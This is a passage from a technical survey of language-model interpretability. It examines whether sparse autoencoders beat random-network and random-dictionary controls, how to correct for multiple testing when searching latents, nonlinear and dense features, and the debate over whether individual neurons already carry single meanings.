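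A component that looks like noise can still be important. A further experiment compared two small image classifiers, one of which had its first two layers frozen at random weights during training. Removing singular values from those layers in each network, until 80 per cent of the total was gone, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy only from 53.5 to 50 per cent but reduced the frozen one's from 46 per cent to chance. The frozen network's later layers had apparently learned to depend on the details of the random matrices.

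### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

No formula like the Marchenko-Pastur law exists for dictionaries, so researchers run the whole method on something random and compare the scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout or everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

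A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated that latent. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the trained network scored higher, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks.

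One measure that did separate them was the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t ,$$

where $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation on its strongest examples. A latent that responds to a single token has $H = 0$, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has $H = \log 8 \approx 2.1$. In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers compute more abstract features. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy isn't proof of abstraction, though, because it was also high in the control, where tokens had no consistent vectors.

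Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The input to a random network may already be sparse, and the network may preserve this. If $y = Az$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wy = (WA)z ,$$

which has the same sparse code $z$ and a new dictionary $WA$. The identity of the current token is one such code, and a latent that detects a single word is easy to describe. The other possibility is that random networks make their input look sparser. In toy experiments, passing even Gaussian noise through a small random network let SAEs reconstruct it with sparser codes. The researchers don't know which effect dominates in language models. They also don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, only that a high average interpretability score doesn't establish that they do.

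Tests with known answers can show a much larger difference between trained and random networks. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs for networks trained to predict chess moves, where the position on the board is known. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the position from their latents, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random network. But the score also reached 0.52 in the first layer, where probes found little information about the board. Leaving out pieces on their starting squares lowered that first-layer score to 0.01.

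### Dictionaries held near random directions

One can also randomise part of the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tried this in three ways. A frozen decoder keeps random dictionary directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps random probes and learns only the thresholds and the dictionary. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

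The table shows scores for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active. "Editing" tests whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity without altering the others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
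| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen latents were also nearly as accurate as those of the trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match trained ones on the standard scores, but they use the best restricted SAE for each score, and no single one does well on all of them. In their significance tests across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs did better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing.

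A minimum cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction also leaves a lot of room for learning. The learned direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score then falls to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. These losses are fairly small, so the room for learning explains only part of the result.

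Korznikov and colleagues hypothesise that SAE training is "lazy", meaning it lowers the loss by making small adjustments to the SAE's random starting weights. After 5 per cent of training, one SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. Under this hypothesis, the encoder may just learn to pick useful combinations from a very large random dictionary, much as the later layers of the image classifier adapted to frozen random layers.

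They also tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. BatchTopK explained 67 per cent of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 feature directions with a cosine above 0.8. TopK matched 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common features. The test is hard because, by the rule of $2k\log(m/k)$ from the experiments with random matrices, even sparse optimisation with the true dictionary would need about 200 dimensions. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned, so the other designs' good reconstructions were misleading.

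Other comparisons with random dictionaries favour training more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE codes to match corresponding terms, for example between libraries of formal mathematics. A trained SAE with 131,072 latents did significantly better than a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations. Shi and colleagues also describe a test in which changing a few latents has to reproduce the effect of changing the prompt. Frozen dictionaries did distinctly worse than trained ones on this test.

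How much better a trained dictionary scores than a baseline depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one on an ablation-based measure, but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. The second ratio also changed with how tightly the baseline was frozen.

Partly trained SAEs provide another baseline, since a useful score should improve during training. Chanin ran a standard set of quality tests on snapshots from several training runs and found that some scores got worse as training continued. Based on this result, tests on synthetic data, and repeated runs, he advises against using two of the standard tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. Both measure how removing selected latents affects classifiers.

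### Luck in a search over latents

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" spots in its brain. They had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about sentiment. Some principal components across its layers correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

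If none of an SAE's million latents is related to a concept, about 50,000 will still pass a test at the 5 per cent level. With 100 labelled passages, the best of these unrelated latents would have a correlation of around 0.5 with the label, and with 1,000 passages around 0.16. A latent that is active on each passage with probability 1/2, regardless of the label, matches all of 20 yes-or-no labels with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, so a search of a million such latents finds about one perfect match.

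The simplest protection is to choose the latent on one set of passages and test it on another, where a chance association is unlikely to recur. The Bonferroni correction instead divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With a million latents, each needs a $p$-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5 per cent but may miss weak effects.

A researcher who can tolerate a few mistakes can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the latents selected. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $M$ $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ with

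$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\, q ,$$

and selects the first $i$ latents. Suppose 100 of a million latents are truly related to the concept and have tiny $p$-values. With $q = 0.1$, the procedure selects about 111 latents, 11 of them by luck, at a cut-off of about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but latents can depend on one another in other ways.

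Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because it preserves the dependence between latents. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for latents in Qwen3-1.7B that were more active when the model answered introspective questions than when it wrote recipes or repair instructions. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference among about 32,000 latents each time. The real comparison covers the same number of latents, so if its largest difference exceeds all 200 from the shuffles, $p$ is $1/201$. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation, even after a search over so many latents. But the two kinds of answer differ in many ways, and the test doesn't show which one the latent responds to.

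### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, a method from high-dimensional statistics. Each latent gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the label beyond what the real latents contain. A classifier with an L1 penalty then receives the real latents and the copies together. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights of latent $j$ and its copy, the score is

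$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

A latent that adds nothing to the others is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of scores below $-\tau$ therefore estimates how many of the scores above $\tau$ are false discoveries, and the method picks the smallest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q .$$

Enkhbayar applied this to the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences, using the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents.

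The guarantee holds only if the copies have the right joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were Gaussian, but latents are never negative and many are usually zero, so the true error rate could be higher than 10 per cent. The results also come from a single random seed. Enkhbayar calls the other 383 latents noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also miss the cut-off because its effect is weak or because other latents carry the same information.

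There is little other published work of this kind on SAEs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, encourages statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

### Random networks and random directions as controls

Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations in the random BERT model, but a probe trained on its activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This isn't luck, because words carry information about sentiment and a random network passes some of it on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends repeating the analysis on $B$ randomised networks and computing

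$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high}\}}{B + 1} .$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a $p$-value below 0.05, if the trained network beats them all.

Interventions need a random control too, since a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents at once in Qwen, the model began to fill recipes and instructions with placeholders. A detector flagged 7 of 72 answers. When they pushed the activations equally far in random directions, it flagged 6 of 2,400. The random pushes still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

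Even a latent that passes a strict statistical test may have little effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and switched them off. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", 39 latents passed. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern was general. Linear probes correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17 to 35 per cent of the single-latent ablations that had an effect. The probes used only the last token, so they predicted no change for latents active only earlier in the prompt, which may be why they did worse than guessing.

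The number of dimensions is part of the problem. Guo and colleagues compared prompts of the same length with the same answer, at most 11 at a time, and the differences between 11 activation vectors span at most 10 dimensions. An intervention usually moves the activations almost entirely outside that small space, in directions where the observed data don't constrain the model's response. Correcting for multiple tests can't supply the missing information, but the network's gradient can, because it measures how the output responds to a small change in any direction. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of the same ablations.

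## Whether real activations fit the sparse linear model

A dictionary can outperform every random control and still describe the activations badly, because the model $y = Az$ may not hold. It requires each feature to have one fixed direction, few features to be active at once, and the features together to account for nearly all of the activation vector. Interest in the model also rests on the belief that neurons respond to unrelated things because the network stores more features than it has neurons. Several researchers disputed that belief in late 2026.

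### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues searched for features that need more than one direction. They grouped the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In one group the seven days of the week lay on a circle, in order. In another the twelve months did. The part of the activation vector that stands for day $j$ is then roughly

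$$r\,(\cos\theta_j\, a + \sin\theta_j\, b), \qquad \theta_j = \frac{2\pi j}{7} ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it does not split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. The circle's two coordinates are neither kind of part. Their squares always add up to $r^2$, so knowing one determines the other up to sign, and both are usually nonzero at once.

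Mistral 7B also seems to use the circle to compute its answers. It correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Moving the activation to another point on the circle, while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, tended to change the model's answer correspondingly.

The sparse model can still reconstruct these activations exactly, using a dictionary with one column per day and a single active latent for each day. The sparsity penalty also favors this dictionary over the two axes, since one latent gives an L1 norm of $r$ and the axes give $r(|\cos\theta_j| + |\sin\theta_j|)$, which is never smaller. But the sparse code loses the arrangement of the days. In it, Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Friday, and the code does not represent adding two days as a rotation.

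A quantity that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day, is harder to fit with a sparse linear model. With $n$ evenly spaced columns and one active at a time, the worst-approximated point on the circle loses a share $\sin^2(\pi/n)$ of its squared length, or about 10 per cent for 10 columns, 1 per cent for 32 and 0.1 per cent for 100. The number of features $m$ then depends on how much error one tolerates, so the splitting that researchers see in larger dictionaries need not stop at any particular size. Anthropic researchers found a similar case in 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. An SAE covered the curve with a series of latents, each active over its own range of counts.

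Circles are still linear in one sense, since the activation is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. A stranger case comes from Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the tokens at different sizes, roughly as

$$y = a_{\text{first}} + 0.1\, a_{\text{second}} + 0.01\, a_{\text{third}} .$$

All three positions can use the same directions, so no projection isolates the second token. Larger networks in the same study used separate directions for each position. The experiment shows that training can produce a representation the linear hypothesis doesn't cover, but it gives little reason to expect many such representations in large language models.

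### The shapes an encoder can find

Even when a concept is present, an SAE may have no latent for it because the concept's activation vectors lie in the wrong sort of region. Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Projecting Assumptions*. They showed that each common encoder amounts to projecting its readings onto some set of permitted codes. For the ReLU the permitted codes are those with no negative entries,

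$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0} \ \|z - (By + t)\|_2^2 ,$$

and for TopK they are those with at most $K$ nonzero entries. The choice of set limits which concepts a single latent can pick out.

A ReLU latent is active wherever $b_i \cdot y + t_i > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a one-dimensional layer represents small, medium and large objects at 1, 2 and 3. A latent can be active for only the small objects or only the large ones, but not for only the medium ones, because any half-line that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3. The dictionary would reconstruct all three perfectly but have no latent for "medium". JumpReLU has the same limitation.

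TopK compares latents with one another, so its boundaries can be more complicated. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, whether the concept in that input varies along one dimension or twenty. In tests with artificial concepts, each design did badly on the concepts that violated its assumption.

Hindupur and colleagues built an alternative called SpaDE, in which each latent has a reference point and becomes active when the activation vector is close to it. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE recovered concepts that the standard designs missed, but its design also relies on an assumption, that concepts form compact clusters. Failing to find a concept with one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

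### Latents that are active much of the time

Most SAEs contain latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Researchers long suspected that these dense latents were an artifact of training. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues examined them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), defining a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, then trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations. Sun and colleagues assigned roles to many of them, such as tracking the position in a sentence or the part of speech, or signalling how uncertain the model is about the next token.

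Many dense latents came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as Dorrell's analysis predicts for quantities that are active more than half the time.

A few dozen dense features barely change $k$. A feature that is active on 30 per cent of tokens adds only 0.3 to the average number active, and if the total is around 100, fifty such features add 15. They do more damage as interference, because a rare feature that overlaps with a dense one is misread on nearly every third token. A more realistic model would give the dense part its own term,

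$$y = Dw + Az + \varepsilon ,$$

where $D$ has $r$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $d$, and $w$ is not sparse. If $D$ is known, projecting $y$ onto the directions perpendicular to all its columns removes the dense part and leaves an ordinary sparse problem in $d - r$ dimensions. For $r = 50$ and $d = 4{,}096$ that costs almost nothing. An SAE has to learn both parts with one penalty that suits only the second.

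### The part no dictionary explains

The largest dictionaries leave much of the activation unexplained. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

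When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation, its errors fall disproportionately in directions that the model uses, so they matter more than random noise of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 by comparing an SAE's reconstruction with random vectors at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions two to four times as much.

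In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Logan Riggs Smith and Max Tegmark examined SAE reconstruction error. A linear regression on the activation $y$ accounted for about half of the variance of the error vector $e = y - \hat y$. A similar regression predicted the squared length of the error with an $R^2$ above 0.9, so the size of the error on a given token is much easier to predict than its direction. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

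An SAE's error can be linearly predictable from the activation $y$ even if $y = Az$ holds. If the SAE shrinks every activation by a tenth, then $\hat y = 0.9y$ and the error is $0.1y$. Features too rare for the SAE to have learned a latent for them also leave a predictable error, if a linear probe can detect them. Better training or more latents would reduce both kinds of error.

The unpredictable half of the error is harder to reconcile with the sparse linear model. Engels and colleagues found that it contained fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, and that SAEs trained on it performed worse. It also caused a proportionate share of the damage to the language model's predictions. This error could come from curved or multidimensional features, or from the encoder computing the codes poorly. To test the encoder, they computed the codes with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching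 pursuit, and the unpredictable error fell only slightly. The amortisation gap is therefore probably not the main cause, although a dictionary trained with a one-pass encoder may contain faults that no later encoder can correct.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

The case for learned dictionaries began with the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the neuron is therefore not a natural unit for human understanding. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but there are others.

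Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with the directions

$$a_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad a_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8) .$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions, so the projections $a_1 \cdot y$ and $a_2 \cdot y$ recover the two values without interference. Rotating the axes would make each neuron respond to only one feature, and classical methods such as independent component analysis can often find that rotation, so this case doesn't require the theory of overcomplete dictionaries.

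A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer hasn't thought of the concept it detects. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers might call a neuron polysemantic if it responded to 7, 13 and 31.

The reverse implication does hold. If a layer has fewer neurons than features, some neuron has to respond to more than one feature. One complication is that current language models use gated neurons, whose output can take either sign. Such a neuron computes

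$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot y)\,(u_i \cdot y), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}} ,$$

and the layer adds $h_i w_i$ to the activation vector, where $w_i$ is a fixed output direction. The first factor works as a gate, since it is close to zero unless $g_i \cdot y$ is positive. The second decides the sign. Researchers call the positive and negative activations the neuron's two poles. A neuron with a different job at each pole is the one-dimensional layer $y = z_1 - z_2$ over again, which can store two rare features. A layer of $n$ neurons with clean poles can therefore hold up to $2n$ features, and a ReLU on each pole reads them.

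### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons mix many concepts, a circuit (the set of components behind a behaviour) should need far more neurons than SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. (This is Aryaman Arora, not the author of the word-sense study.)

Their task was subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent" it should prefer "is". They used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The score $s$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they mean-ablated every unit outside it and computed the faithfulness,

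$$\frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(\text{all}) - s(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $s(\varnothing)$ is the score with every unit ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. They also ran the opposite test, in which they ablated the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit is complete, this brings the same ratio down to 0.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. These counts include a neuron twice if it matters at two places in the sentence. The model has 458,752 neurons. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller at the same quality.

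Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. First, researchers had treated the coordinates of the layer's output, computed by multiplying the neurons by the directions $w_i$, as the neurons. These coordinates have no special status, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. Second, researchers had used a noisy method to estimate each unit's effect. Arora and colleagues instead treated the nonlinear functions as constants on each input, so that a single gradient calculation gives every unit's contribution. This improved the neuron circuits a good deal and the SAE circuits hardly at all. The same findings held when the search used only the original sentences, without their altered partners, and results on two Gemma models were in the same direction.

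A second experiment used 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, the search returned 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the idea of a state had no effect on the model's first choice. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state.

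However, a circuit can be small even if its neurons each represent many unrelated things. The agreement sentences vary in little besides grammatical number, so a neuron that represents number and thirty unrelated things would enter the circuit as easily as one that represents only number. The result removes one claimed advantage of SAEs, but doesn't show what the neurons do on other text. The circuits are also less simple than the neuron counts suggest, since Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 individual connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness.

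### One main job per pole

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

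Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks that it detects a V shape. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version's last layer were. If the original had mixed concepts because it ran out of neurons, the new version should have mixed them just as much, since it had the same number. Instead of mixing concepts, smaller versions had neurons for broader ones, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

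When a neuron does respond to different things, Cammarata's explanation is that it first detected one thing and expanded from there during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the 90 per cent figure measure different things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons to have one main meaning. The network hadn't changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard. The 2023 standard required a short description to account for about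 half of the variance in a neuron's activity. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more formal tests in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. They found that a neuron has most of its effect when it is strongly active, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. An AI agent then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. The second model was right 95 per cent of the time, but the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text, which made the test easy, as in Gurnee and colleagues' test of the paper-title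 neuron.

A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, studied what each neuron contributes to the output, as well as what makes it fire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They interpreted the output direction $w_i$ with the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction in a given layer into the tokens that it makes the model more likely to produce later. They checked these interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

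In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" in both cases, though it would seem polysemantic to anyone looking only at its inputs.

This standard differs from the one that made neurons look mixed, so a low rate of mixed outputs doesn't contradict the mixed inputs that Gurnee and colleagues found for their "social security" neurons. The lens also relies on the tokens a direction promotes, so it could miss a second role that later layers use without turning it into words.

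Shone and Dunlap also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports Yun and colleagues' choice to fit a single dictionary to all the layers of BERT. They report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

### Objections to clean neurons

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

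The idea of growth from a single job makes this objection hard to answer. A chain of small steps leads from "iy" to "do it yourself", but a patient observer could find such a chain between many pairs of concepts. The 90 per cent figure would be more persuasive if people who looked for a single job in an arbitrary mixture usually failed to find one. Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on the threshold. If weaker activations count, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and to steam engines, which he considers related.

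Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they can't easily rule out that it does something else in combination with another neuron. The backup heads in GPT-2 show that this is plausible. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations nobody has seen yet. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text could fail in such situations.

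A third criticism concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rises.

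| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure also excludes a shared group of neurons that is always on. If that group is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if they are all ranked together.

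In mixture-of-experts models, neurons may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

These counts measure sparsity, not whether each neuron has a clear meaning. A model that needed 286,000 neurons for one token would be hard to understand even if each neuron had a single clear meaning, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one prediction.

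### Inside the MLP layers

These neurons are in a transformer's MLP layers. If their poles are nearly clean, the dictionary for those layers' activations is already known. Its columns are the positive and negative coordinate axes, and each neuron's own activation is the code. This dictionary has no reconstruction error or amortisation gap, and researchers who study the same network get the same units without training anything. An SAE for the same layer would have to find something the neurons miss to justify its errors and its dependence on the random seed. Arora and colleagues therefore ask researchers to compare new dictionary methods with neurons.

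Neurons seem to do about as well on practical tasks as one would hope from a method without training. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like the SAE probes in earlier tests. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

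### The residual stream

Most SAEs for language models are trained on the residual stream, a running total to which each attention head and MLP layer adds its output. The next layer receives this total as its activation vector. The stream's coordinates have no special status, because no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, so they may not be interpretable even if individual neurons are.

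The stream is also much more crowded. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to its 4,096 dimensions, about 112 per dimension. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in a well-trained network close to its full capacity. She thinks having it in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a method for splitting a network's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

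The researcher's position is better here than in ordinary dictionary learning, because the weights contain every neuron's output direction. After the last layer, the stream is

$$y = \sum_i h_i w_i + (\text{token embedding}) + (\text{outputs of the attention heads}) ,$$

so a large part of one possible $A$ can be read straight from the network.

But this code isn't sparse enough to recover. The largest Gemma 3 model has a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so a unique sparse code could have at most half that many active columns, or 2,688. The model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, more than a hundred times as many. A researcher can avoid this problem by recording the neurons directly, but the later layers receive only $y$, so they can't read the neurons one by one and must respond to sums over many of them.

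This suggests that the features of the stream are groups of neurons with similar outputs, such as all those that add "John". Shone and Dunlap's results on facts fit this, since the many neurons behind one fact tended to represent related concepts. Grouping the known directions $w_i$ might then give a better starting dictionary than random weights, though we would still have to work out the attention heads' contributions.

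The Jacobian lens provides another dictionary that researchers can compute from the network. It gives each layer a set of vectors tied to tokens, and these vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. Anthropic researchers found that typically only about 25 of the concepts these vectors represent are strongly active at once, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *No Space Like J-Space*. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the rule that fitted the experiments with random matrices would require about 430 dimensions, far fewer than a large model has. This part of the activation therefore seems to largely fit the sparse model.

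However, this sparse component is only part of the activation vector. When the researchers removed it, the model lost some abilities that depend on internal reasoning but stayed coherent and kept most of its other abilities. Those depend on the rest of the vector, for which no comparably sparse dictionary is known.
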